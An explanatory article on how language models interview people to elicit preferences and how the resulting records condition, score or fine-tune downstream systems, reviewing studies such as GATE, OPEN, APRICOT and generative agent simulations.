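# Training and guiding AI systems with preferences gathered by language models

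## How one model gathers preferences and another learns from them

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants in enough detail that another person or a machine can act on it. Librarians do it when they question a visitor about a vague request, and market researchers do it with surveys. In recent years, researchers have also used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do it. The model interviews a person, and a second system, such as a news recommender, a robot or another language model, then uses the answers.

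With older methods, someone who wants software to follow their taste can label many examples or write a description and hope it covers the odd cases. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reader who says they enjoy tennis articles. That reader might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their serve, and marking a few tennis articles "yes" would not show whether they also want tennis satire. A follow-up question would help clarify this. Li and colleagues use the term generative active task elicitation for their approach, in which a model works out what somebody wants through open-ended conversation.

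Large platforms have partly adopted this approach. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), Threads users can change what their feed shows by typing "Dear Algo" and a request in a public post. MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) describes similar written prompts on Facebook. Users of both products have to think of the request themselves, whereas an interviewing model can bring up preferences they forgot to mention.

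### One reader, five minutes

The process has four parts. The tennis reader, whom we will call Maya, is the respondent. The interviewing model asks her questions for five minutes, the time that Li and colleagues allowed. The interview produces a preference record, which may be the raw transcript, a summary, a set of labels or a list of numerical weights. The downstream system is the news recommender, which never interacts with Maya and receives only the record.

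The model first asks Maya what she likes to read, and she says tennis and a bit of politics. When it asks follow-up questions, she says she mostly prefers coaching articles to match reports and probably wouldn't read an article about yoga and mental health. After five minutes, the model condenses the transcript into a record of a few lines (tennis coaching first, some politics, no wellness), which the recommender uses to rank the morning's articles. To check the record, researchers show Maya articles that never came up in the interview and ask which she would rather read. A good record predicts these held-out choices.

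One model can fill two of these roles, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4, an OpenAI model, both asked the questions and predicted the choices. *PILOT* (2025), a set of controls for social media feeds, separates the roles. A language model helps people put their wishes into words, and a fixed program ranks posts using stored preferences that users can inspect and correct.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews people about their preferences and builds custom feeds from their answers for the social network Bluesky. OpenAI's GPT-5 asked about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then the tone and quality of posts, and wrote a specification. The system filtered up to 20,000 posts with one prompt and ranked the remaining posts with another. Each of the 400 participants first wrote their own description of a feed,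 and later compared the feed it produced with a second one. Among those whose second feed came from an interview, 48% preferred it, 29% preferred the feed from their own description and 23% had no preference. A control group instead wrote a second description, with the interviewer's goals as written hints; 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the old one. The questioning itself therefore seems to help, at least when people judge the feed minutes later.

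Information can be lost or added at every handover. Popowski and colleagues noticed that participants often echoed the model's suggestions during the interview and sometimes copied and pasted them, so a phrase in the transcript may have come from the model. The model can also add details when it writes up the interview. In their own description, one participant asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. The specification produced after the interview was US-focused, called for a source link and two to four sentences of facts, and marked posts down for long runs of statistics. The participant may well have agreed to all this when asked, but the two texts alone don't show how much of it they wanted beforehand.

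*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small extraction model that turns stretches of dialogue into entries, each pairing a situation with what the assistant should do in it. The model caught 97.5% of the preferences it should have found, but only 37.7% of the entries it wrote were correct. The designers chose to accept many wrong entries in order to miss few preferences, and they filter out the excess at a later step.

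Losses are harder to spot. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* includes a baseline in which a model asks one question per turn and then writes a profile for another assistant.

In that 2026 paper's profile format, each preference has a value from 1 to 5 and a note of what the user said to support it. The profile omits subjects on which the user has no strong preference, so the second assistant gets the same profile whether the user was indifferent or was never asked. Popowski and colleagues say their system's main weakness is how it handles priorities. Participants could rate each answer only as mildly preferred, preferred or essential, and one who wanted Star Wars posts got some unrelated posts too. The ranker also scores one post at a time, so it cannot provide a balanced mix for users who want one.

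### Three ways to use the record

The simplest way to use the record is conditioning, in which the developer places it in the downstream model's input and leaves the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, unchanged. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full transcript and a new article, and asked it for the probability that the reader would want the article. If it put 0.8 on "yes", it scored 0.8 when the reader said yes and 0.2 when the reader said no. Conditioning requires no training and is easy to undo, because deleting the transcript removes its influence. But the transcript doesn't show how heavily the model weighs one remark against another.

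An explicit utility model puts those weights in the open. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, had GPT-4 list ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. Each reader gets a weight for each feature, and an article's score is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its weight. The system picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. To get from scores to predictions it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person picks option A over option B:

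$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. Suppose Maya's weights are 1.5 for tennis coaching, 0.5 for match reports and −0.5 for celebrity news. A coaching article scores 1.5 and a match report scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 0.73 probability that she picks the coaching article. If the match report also covers a player's wedding, its score falls to 0 and the probability rises to 0.82.

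The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from the assumption that an option's appeal at any moment is its score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Scores also put all options in a single order, so no set of scores can fit a reader who usually chooses coaching over politics, politics over cooking, and cooking over coaching.

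Fine-tuning, the remaining use, changes the downstream model's parameters. Say the news service wants a model that writes Maya a morning digest. Training needs pairs: two digests for the same request, one that she prefers and one that she rejects. In the usual method, as Zeng and colleagues set it out, developers first train a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them. For each pair the training loss is

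$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve from above. A reward model that puts the preferred digest 1 point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair; one that puts it 1 point behind incurs 1.31. Then comes reinforcement learning. The digest model writes, the reward model scores, and training shifts the digest model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

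Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses each digest's gain, meaning its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference copy. In the ideal solution to the penalised problem, the difference in reward between two digests equals a constant times the difference in their gains. Developers can therefore replace the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula with that constant times the difference in gains, and train the model directly on the pairs.

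An interview yields such pairs only if the model asks for comparisons. Otherwise a person or a model has to turn "coaching before match reports" into pairs of digests, and that step can add more content. One person also gives few answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated replies from 21 language models, with a median of six conversations each. Information about the individual improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of everyone pooled together improved it by 1.11 points. This result gives developers a reason to pool many people's records before training on them, although it comes from surveys and ratings rather than interviews.

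### Who supplies the judgement

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of human feedback, in which developers draw pairs of replies from an initial model and annotators pick the reply they prefer in each pair. The developers learn which reply an annotator preferred but not why, and if both replies lack something the annotator cares about, the data will not show it. Most preference training starts this way rather than with an interview. In an interview, Maya can bring up something that no pair of articles would have revealed, for instance that she reads on her phone between lessons and wants short pieces.

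In AI feedback, a language model rather than a person judges each output, using scoring criteria that a developer wrote. In an interview, the model frames the questions, but Maya makes the judgment.

These categories overlap in real systems. In one of Li and colleagues' methods, GPT-4 invented an article and asked whether the reader would want it, which comes close to ordinary human feedback. In the Bluesky study, a model scored every post, as in AI feedback, but used criteria drawn from a conversation with the participant. Whatever its source, the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Optimising too hard for the proxy can produce results that people want less, a failure known as over-optimisation.

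### What Maya says, picks and values

What people say they want can differ from what they choose when the options are in front of them, even in mundane cases. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Handa and colleagues asked readers to rank the ten news features by importance and found that the rankings poorly predicted which articles the readers chose.

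Chen and colleagues show that the gap depends on what people talk about. PRISM's participants had rated how much they cared about attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety, but the feature most strongly associated with their later ratings was the length of a reply, which was not in the survey. A reply one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Broad priorities carried some information, since people who ranked an attribute highly tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not predict how much weight a person gave to length. People who had specifically asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations did give length less weight afterwards. These findings are correlations, but they support having an interviewer ask "shorter than this?" rather than whether conciseness matters.

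A value is different again, because it is what a person would still consider worth having after reflection. Maya may ask for coaching articles, click on a story about the player's wedding, and think on reflection that she ought to know what her town council is doing. Popowski and colleagues raise this worry about their own tool, that people with full control of a feed might live on "candy" and leave the "vegetables". Held-out choices can't settle whether this happens, because they only test a record against more choices.

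### Five views and three questions

Researchers disagree about what a preference record is good for. Some treat it as an instruction and give the conversation to a capable model to follow. Others treat the answers as evidence about a hidden utility, which statistical methods can estimate from noisy replies. A third group treats the record as training data for changing how a model behaves for everyone who uses it. A fourth group treats it as public input that gives many people a say in how shared AI systems act. A fifth group argues that what people tell a model is a poor stand-in for what they value, even if it predicts their next click well.

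These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the interview changes the answers. If Maya talks herself into wanting coaching articles while the model questions her, anyone who treats the record as an instruction need not worry, since she may still like the feed. But the change matters a great deal to anyone who reports the answers as public opinion or assumes that the utility existed before the interview. The second question is how much of the record comes from the model. This matters most for training data, because one model's habits can then pass into the next. The third is whether the record still serves people once developers optimise a system for it. An error that lowers a prediction test score by a fraction of a point may do far more harm when training rewards a system for exploiting it.

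## First view: use the conversation as the instruction

Li and colleagues argue for conditioning a capable model on the whole conversation, so that the transcript serves as a long, detailed prompt. They say the transcript should work better than the prompt most people would write themselves, because prompts are harder to write than they look.

To describe her taste in news, Maya has to think of the features that matter to her, such as topic and length, decide how much each one counts, and foresee how her rules will apply to articles she hasn't seen. A blank text box doesn't help with any of this, and people tend not to notice what they have left out. Participants who had written a description of their reading tastes rated its coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but at 3.9 after they saw the test articles.

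### Weighing effort against accuracy

Li and colleagues use the word specification for whatever the person supplies, be it labels, a written prompt or a transcript. A good specification takes little effort to produce and lets a model predict the person's judgements. They combine both aims in one quantity, averaged over people, which a method should make as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat f(s))\big]$$

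Here $s$ is the specification and $C(s)$ is the effort it requires from the person, for example in minutes or typed words. The function $f$ gives the person's judgement of any item, $\hat f(s)$ gives the model's predictions, and $A$ is the average gap between the two. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much effort a better prediction is worth.

Suppose Maya could spend two minutes writing a prompt that leaves the predictions off by 0.40 on average, or five minutes answering questions that reduce the average error to 0.35. With $\beta$ at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.01 per minute, the prompt scores 0.42 and the interview 0.40, so the interview is better because its score is lower. If her time is worth twice as much, $\alpha$ is 0.02 and the scores are 0.44 and 0.45, so she should write the prompt.

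Li and colleagues called $A$ a measure of alignment in their 2023 preprint, which, taken literally, would have made the formula reward bad predictions. They called it a distance in the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They don't optimise the formula in either version. Instead, they fix each person's time at five minutes and compare the predictions.

GATE (generative active task elicitation) differs from older methods in two ways. It is interactive, so later questions depend on earlier answers, whereas passive methods collect all their information at once. It also accepts free text, while many methods accept only labels on examples.

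| | Labelled examples | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Supervised learning: the person labels a set of examples | Prompting: the person writes a description |
| **Interactive** | Active learning: the system picks each new example to label | GATE: a model asks questions and the person replies in words |

Li and colleagues tried GATE with three kinds of question. In what they call generative active learning, the model invents a concrete case, such as an article about fusion cuisine, and asks the person to judge it. The person may never have considered such a case before. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone enjoys articles about health, are easy to answer and can cover whole subjects at once. Open-ended questions, such as what hobbies someone has and why they enjoy them, can draw out the most information, but they can also be too broad or hard to answer.

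These interviews were more rigid than an ordinary conversation. In early trials, people chatted freely with the model, which sometimes repeated itself or lost track of the task after a stray remark. In the final system, the model only asked questions, and participants were told not to ask any back.

### The five-minute experiment

Each of the 388 participants used one method on one topic, with 19 to 31 people in each group. The topics were news articles, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. After using the method for up to five minutes, participants judged a fixed test set of 16 articles, 28 bread-stealing scenarios or 54 addresses. GPT-4 ran the interviews and then predicted these judgements from the transcripts.

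People disagreed enough for the test questions to be worth asking. The average entropy of their answers was 0.77 bits, roughly that of a question that 77% of people answer the same way. A model could therefore do fairly well by guessing the majority answer, and an interview had to improve on that baseline.

In the comparison groups, no model asked questions. For each topic, one group had up to five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences. For news only, two more groups labelled real articles from a Microsoft collection of 160,000. One group saw random articles. For the other, the researchers sorted articles into 15 clusters and drew from each in turn, so that the labels would cover varied subjects.

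The basic score is the probability that GPT-4 gave to the answer the person chose. Li and colleagues had first tried yes-or-no predictions, but GPT-4 tended to give the same answer for the whole test set. They measured how far the probability rose above GPT-4's score with no information about the person, repeated this for every minute of the interview, and took the area under the resulting curve. This measure favors methods that improve quickly. If one method gains 0.10 in the first minute and then stalls, while another climbs steadily to 0.10 over five minutes, both end at 0.10, but their areas are 0.45 and 0.25.

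GATE's clearest win was on news, where open-ended questions significantly outperformed written prompts and both kinds of labelling. On the ethics of stealing bread, open-ended questions roughly matched written prompts, though with about 30 people per method, the study had little power to detect a modest difference.

In the email task, open-ended questions also significantly beat written prompts, but GPT-4 did slightly worse with written prompts than with no information at all. Of the three kinds of question, only those about invented cases did significantly better than asking nothing. Beating the written prompts therefore shows little about how much the model learned from the open-ended questions.

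Part of GATE's advantage was speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the final predictions, after the full five minutes, GATE was still generally ahead, but not always by a statistically significant margin. They conclude that the predictions become good quickly and then level off, so more questions may not be worth the time. The speed still helps someone who has only a minute to spare.

It is less clear which kind of question works best. In the preprint, Li and colleagues stressed that yes-or-no questions beat written prompts on every topic, though not significantly on the moral one. In the conference version, they credited open-ended questions instead. With groups this small, I expect the ranking would change if the study were repeated.

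Participants found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and they found the yes-or-no questions and invented cases somewhat easier. Li and colleagues saw no sign that the questioning had shifted people's preferences. They also found that GPT-4 could stand in for participants on news and email but not on the moral topic.

### Rules that people write and then break

Li and colleagues suggest that the written prompts failed on email because people misdescribed their own standards, though they allow that it may have been chance. One participant gave the rule ".com or co.uk" but later accepted a ".edu" address, which a model following the rule would have predicted they would refuse. The participant probably thought of familiar addresses and wrote down their endings, without meaning to exclude universities.

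This is a problem for treating the record as an instruction, because following it more faithfully makes the prediction worse. Interviews don't remove the problem. GPT-4 asked another participant whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign. The participant said no, but then accepted "user@domain.edu", which has one. Li and colleagues call the earlier answer noisy, but the participant may only have meant that a full stop isn't required, in which case the two answers agree.

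The example comes from a rerun in which Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 had correctly predicted that the participant would accept the address, but GPT-4o interpreted the "no" as a sign that they would reject it, so a newer model does not necessarily interpret a person's answers more accurately. When GPT-4o made the predictions, open-ended questions still beat every alternative on news but fell behind on email.

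### Two hours instead of five minutes

GATE's interviews and test cover the same narrow topic. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives, then tested whether a model given each person's transcript could answer for them on many other subjects.

An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States. The questions covered childhood, work, health, money, politics and policing. Each of the 99 scripted questions had a time limit, and within that limit GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on. Each interview included about 82 follow-ups, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. In a pilot of 35 interviews, ten of them conducted by humans, transcripts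 from the AI and human interviewers predicted survey answers about equally well.

To build each agent, the researchers gave a model a participant's full transcript, as in GATE, and told it to answer as that participant would. The agents and participants then completed the same tests: the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances), a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, and five economic games, which the participants played for real money.

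### Why the score allows for inconsistency

Participants retook all the tests two weeks later and repeated only 81% of their own answers on the General Social Survey. Suppose Maya says that the courts are too lenient, then two weeks later says that they are about right. An agent that predicts her second answer gets the first one wrong, but the error is due as much to Maya's inconsistency as to the agent. Park and colleagues therefore divided each agent's accuracy by the person's consistency. The agents matched 69% of the answers, and 69 divided by 81 gives the study's best-known figure, 0.85.

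That figure includes everything a model could guess without an interview. Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The figure also does not mean that the agents got 85% of the answers right.

An agent can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. If someone answers a question "yes" 80% of the time, at random, they give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. An agent that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, so it scores 0.80/0.68, or 1.18. On a few survey questions, the agents did score slightly above 1.

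### The same transcripts with newer models

In a 2026 revision, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues report the raw accuracy first, with participants' consistency beside it. They rebuilt the agents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay, leaving 150 questions.

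| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers matched | Correlation on personality traits | Average error in the games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and politics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Their other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
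| *The person, two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the survey, the interview agents closed just under half of the gap between the demographic agents and people's own consistency. The agents given self-descriptions did no better than the demographic agents, which seems to support Li and colleagues' low opinion of what people write unaided. But the comparison is lopsided, because participants wrote only a paragraph introducing themselves as if to a stranger, while the interview lasted two hours.

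The advantage over ordinary surveys has held up less well. In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that interviews beat survey answers, but they had withheld every survey answer in the same category as the question being predicted. In the revision, they withhold only the questions being predicted, and interviews and surveys perform equally well. In a separate check on 100 people with GPT-4o agents, survey-based agents matched 64% of answers when only the target question was withheld and 60% when its whole block was withheld, while interview-based agents matched 64%. So an interview is most useful when the person has not already answered similar questions.

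Better models have been more accurate with the same transcripts. On a sample of 50 participants, using the same prompt, accuracy rose five percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached 70%. Opus 5.5 matched that score on the same people, and giving it more time to reason made no difference. The participants themselves repeated 80% of their own answers. Since two companies' models reached the same accuracy, the remaining errors may come more from what the transcripts leave out than from how well the models read them.

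The absolute figures warrant some caution because the 1,052 participants are those who came back for the second round, and the agents were about four points less accurate for people who dropped out. Rich records helped both groups by similar amounts, however. Three members of the team have founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, and made the revisions afterwards.

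### What a transcript can and cannot supply

Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 check the transcripts of 200 participants for answers to the survey questions. Participants had stated the answer outright for 10.5% of questions, and stated or implied it for 41%. For example, someone who says they have been on disability benefits for 17 years has in effect answered whether they have a supervisor at work. Other inferences are less certain, such as predicting a view on the death penalty from a remark about being very liberal.

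The transcripts contained or implied the answers to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and 24% of those about social and moral ones. A model that acts on people's preferences mostly needs their opinions, so a general life interview leaves a lot to inference. A short interview on the topic at hand may work better.

When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript's questions and answers, the agents kept 74% of their lead over the demographic agents. This doesn't show that a 24-minute interview would do as well, because random deletion still leaves answers from all over a two-hour conversation. Agents given a bullet-point summary kept 91% of the lead, which is encouraging for systems that store a few lines about each person instead of a recording.

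The agents failed to predict how participants would play the games. In one game, participants divided five dollars between themselves and a stranger, and in another they chose how much to pay into a common pot. No agent predicted these choices better than guessing the average for every participant, and interviews did not reduce the error. The agents' choices were too close to whatever would earn the most money. The transcripts gave some basis for a prediction in only 5.5% of cases. An agent that bargains or spends on someone's behalf may not have learned from their life story how generous they are.

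Agents that are fairly accurate individually can also mislead as a group. Park and colleagues ran five published psychology experiments on both participants and agents. In 2024 they reported a correlation of 0.98 between the effect sizes in the two groups, but they later found an error in their script, and the corrected figure is 0.68. With Opus 5.5 the correlation is 0.91, yet the typical effect among the interview-based agents was about five times as large as among the participants. The agents' answers also varied less than people's. A researcher who used the agents to plan a study would therefore recruit too few participants.

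The cost of a long interview also counts against it in Li and colleagues' formula. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. Once they had the transcript, 244 answers from an Opus 5.5 agent cost 72 cents at list prices. They recommend long interviews only where one record will serve many purposes, and point out that a conversation about fashion would be of little use for predicting someone's exercise habits.

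A short interview depends more heavily on good questions, but neither study calculates which question is worth asking next. Park and colleagues relied on a script and time limits, while Li and colleagues told the model to ask whatever would reveal the most. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, an open-weight model, the predictions about news were about as good, but Mixtral tended to keep asking about the same subject. One reader mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction and got question after question about it. More than ten turns later, the reader asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to prepare for emergencies.

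## Second view: treat answers as evidence in a statistical model

Li and colleagues used the language model to choose each question. All four later worked with Handa, Gal and Pavlick on OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), in which a statistical model chooses the questions and tracks what the answers imply, while the language model supplies the vocabulary and the wording.

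Handa and colleagues argue that this split suits what each part is good at. A language model can list the aspects of a news article that people tend to care about and phrase questions that anyone can answer. It is much worse at estimating its remaining uncertainty about a particular reader, so it can't work out which question would help most. Statisticians have had methods for choosing informative questions since the 1950s, but these methods need a list of features, and nobody has a ready-made one for what Maya likes to read.

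### From ten features to a prediction

OPEN goes through six steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the domain and lists ten features that an article may or may not have, such as sport, politics or science.
2. GPT-4 ranks the features by likely importance, and the ranking sets the prior, which is what the system believes before Maya has said anything. Every weight starts out centred on zero, so OPEN doesn't assume that she likes the top feature. It only allows for larger weights, positive or negative, on features near the top of the list.
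3. The statistical model considers every comparison between two imaginary articles with two features each. Ten features allow 990 such comparisons, and the model picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 puts the comparison into words and invents a headline and a one-sentence summary for each option.
5. Maya picks an option, and the statistical model updates its beliefs about her weights.
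6. To predict her choice between two real articles, GPT-4 rates both on the ten features, and the statistical model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to their scores.

The update in the fifth step follows Bayes' rule, under which a set of weights becomes more probable if it made Maya's answer likely. OPEN can't calculate the result exactly, so it approximates it with a group of imaginary readers, each with their own ten weights. After each answer, it counts each reader more or less heavily, depending on how likely that reader was to answer as Maya did. It then draws a new group that resembles the best matches. The final group is the preference record, from which a developer can estimate Maya's weight on politics and see how certain that estimate is.

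### What a question is worth

Expected information gain is the amount by which a question should reduce uncertainty, averaged over the answers the person might give:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, q]\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the person's weights, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the answer. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

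Suppose OPEN has narrowed Maya's preferences down to two equally likely profiles. One has a weight of 2 on sport, the other has a weight of 2 on science, and all other weights are 0. OPEN could ask whether she prefers an article about sport and politics or one about science and celebrity. Under the sport profile, the first article scores 2 and the second scores 0, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she would choose the first with probability 0.88. Under the science profile, that probability is 0.12. If she chooses the first article, the probability of the sport profile rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. The other answer would reduce the uncertainty by the same amount, so the question provides about 0.47 bits of information.

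Other questions are worth nothing, even when OPEN can't predict the answer:

| Question | Sport reader picks the first | Science reader picks the first | Uncertainty about the answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport and politics, or science and celebrity? | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Sport and science, or politics and celebrity? | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Politics and travel, or celebrity and food? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 |

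In the second row, both readers would probably choose the first option, so the choice doesn't help tell them apart. In the third, each reader would be equally likely to choose either option.

The value of a question also depends on earlier answers. After Maya has answered "sport and politics", asking the same question again is worth only 0.21 bits. A second identical answer would move the odds to 98:2, and the opposite answer would bring them back to 50:50. This handles contradictions neatly, but the formula assumes that the random error in each answer is independent. People who are asked the same question twice will often repeat themselves, which would make OPEN more confident than it should be.

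### Separating the questions from the predictions

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news, with 39 to 48 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs. The pairs were drawn from 30 *New York Times* articles on subjects ranging from cooking to the fighting in Myanmar. As in Li and colleagues' study, faster progress earned a higher score.

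OPEN scored higher than any of the alternatives. To find out why, Handa and colleagues first had the statistical model and GPT-4 predict people's choices from the same questions and answers. The statistical model predicted better, so GPT-4 was not making full use of the evidence it had. Next, they used the statistical model for all predictions and varied whether OPEN or GPT-4 chose the comparisons. OPEN's comparisons worked better.

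The second result may be partly due to GPT-4's prompt, which instructed it to aim for breadth rather than depth and to cover different aspects of the person's preferences each time. One participant complained that GPT-4 should have compared their earlier choices with each other, but the prompt discouraged this.

When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions did far better than either kind of comparison, which supports Li and colleagues' approach. The full OPEN system still did better than GPT-4 with open-ended questions. Handa and colleagues could not pair open-ended questions with the statistical model, because OPEN can only update on a choice between two options. We therefore can't tell from their study whether that pairing would have done even better.

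Open-ended questions also drew the sharpest complaints. One participant felt the chatbot ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another said it kept asking the same question. The transcripts support both complaints. Participants rated OPEN's questions as no more demanding than the others.

The language model's wording mattered too. In another condition, participants saw OPEN's comparisons as raw lists of feature values and had to work out the meaning themselves. Predictions were significantly worse, and one person reported being "thoroughly confused".

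Participants' rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly, and OPEN also lost accuracy when Handa and colleagues reduced its learned weights to a ranking. This suggests that much of the useful information lies in how far apart the weights are, which people find hard to state. A ranking by importance also doesn't distinguish likes from dislikes, so a reader who strongly dislikes celebrity news has no obvious place to put it.

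### What ten features leave out

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN in one domain, with one language model and participants in the United States. The ten features on GPT-4's list stay fixed for the whole interview, so if length is not among them, OPEN cannot learn from Maya's answers that she wants short pieces.

The scores are also simple sums. No set of weights fits a reader who enjoys science and food but avoids articles about the science of food, because two positive weights always add up to a higher score. Developers could add a feature for the combination, but they would have to know they needed it.

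One way around these limits is to drop the weights and reason about a list of complete candidates. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) does this for online shopping. GPT-4 played a customer who wanted one of ten products of the same type, such as phone cases. A second instance of GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions and judged, for each product, which answers would fit its description. The program then asked the question that should leave the least uncertainty. When all ten products are still possible, a question that splits them five and five gives one bit of information, while one that picks out a single product gives about half a bit on average.

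Over 150 shopping tasks, three questions chosen this way found the right product more often than four questions that GPT-4 chose unaided, even when the prompt told GPT-4 to reason first. That is close to the best possible, since three yes-or-no answers can separate at most eight products. The method is brittle because it treats each answer as either consistent or inconsistent with a product, so one mistaken answer permanently rules out the right one. In OPEN, a mistaken answer would only lower the right product's odds. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) also reports that a shopping assistant finds the customer's preferred product more often when it picks questions by information gain.

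### A robot puts away the shopping

The same problem arises when a robot learns by watching people instead of reading their descriptions. In *APRICOT*, Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to put groceries in a fridge the way its owner would, after seeing the owner do it twice. Two demonstrations are consistent with many different preferences. If the apples and the grapes both went on the top shelf, the owner may want all fruit there, or may just have put those items where there was room.

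A list of numerical features would represent rules of this kind poorly, so APRICOT writes its candidate rules in plain language. A language model proposes five rules that fit both demonstrations, then two questions for each pair of rules, 20 in total. The model estimates how the owner would answer under each rule by playing an owner who holds that rule. APRICOT asks the question with the highest expected information gain and uses the answer to update the probabilities of the five rules.

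It stops asking questions once one plan for the groceries would do nearly as well as the best available plan under every rule that remains likely. If two rules disagree only about drinks and there are no drinks to put away, asking which one is right would waste the owner's time. *VISTA* (2026), which steers a language model towards a person's values using a few survey answers, also avoids questions that would add little. It picks the survey question that should reveal most about the answers it will have to predict later, and stops when the best remaining question should reveal only a small fraction of what the best one would have revealed at the start.

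In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT found a rule equivalent to the owner's 58% of the time, after asking 2.15 questions on average. A language model that ran the whole conversation found one 39% of the time and asked more than three times as many questions, because it tended to go through every possible rule for a category. A version that first listed candidate rules, as APRICOT does, but let the language model choose the questions found one 43% of the time with about four questions. In one example, this version misinterpreted the owner's "no" and chose the wrong candidate. A model that asked no questions found an equivalent rule 35% of the time.

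APRICOT still failed in 42% of cases, and no question can help if none of the five candidates is right, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. They also ran nine scenarios on a real robot, which placed 89% of items correctly even in the most crowded fridges. But they counted an item as correct if it followed the rule that APRICOT had inferred, so the figure measures the robot's planning and is only weak evidence of whether the owner would have been happy.

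### Taking the probabilities from the language model

APRICOT already relies on a language model to guess how people would answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) builds a general method on this idea, with no fixed list of features or products. The language model proposes possible answers to whatever the system is meant to find out, such as descriptions of a person's taste in films. It also proposes questions, and the method estimates information gain from the probabilities that the model assigns to each reply.

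Several earlier methods took a shortcut and asked the question whose answer was hardest to predict. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a system that is trying to learn someone's taste in films. It could ask about their favourite ice cream, which is hard to guess, but the answer would reveal nothing about their taste in films. The politics-and-travel question in the table above has the same flaw. BED-LLM subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the system knew the person's taste in films, so the ice-cream question scores zero.

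Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out, and that it narrowed its proposals to a few candidates too soon. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew longer. BED-LLM therefore checks each candidate against every previous answer, discards those that don't fit and treats the rest as equally likely.

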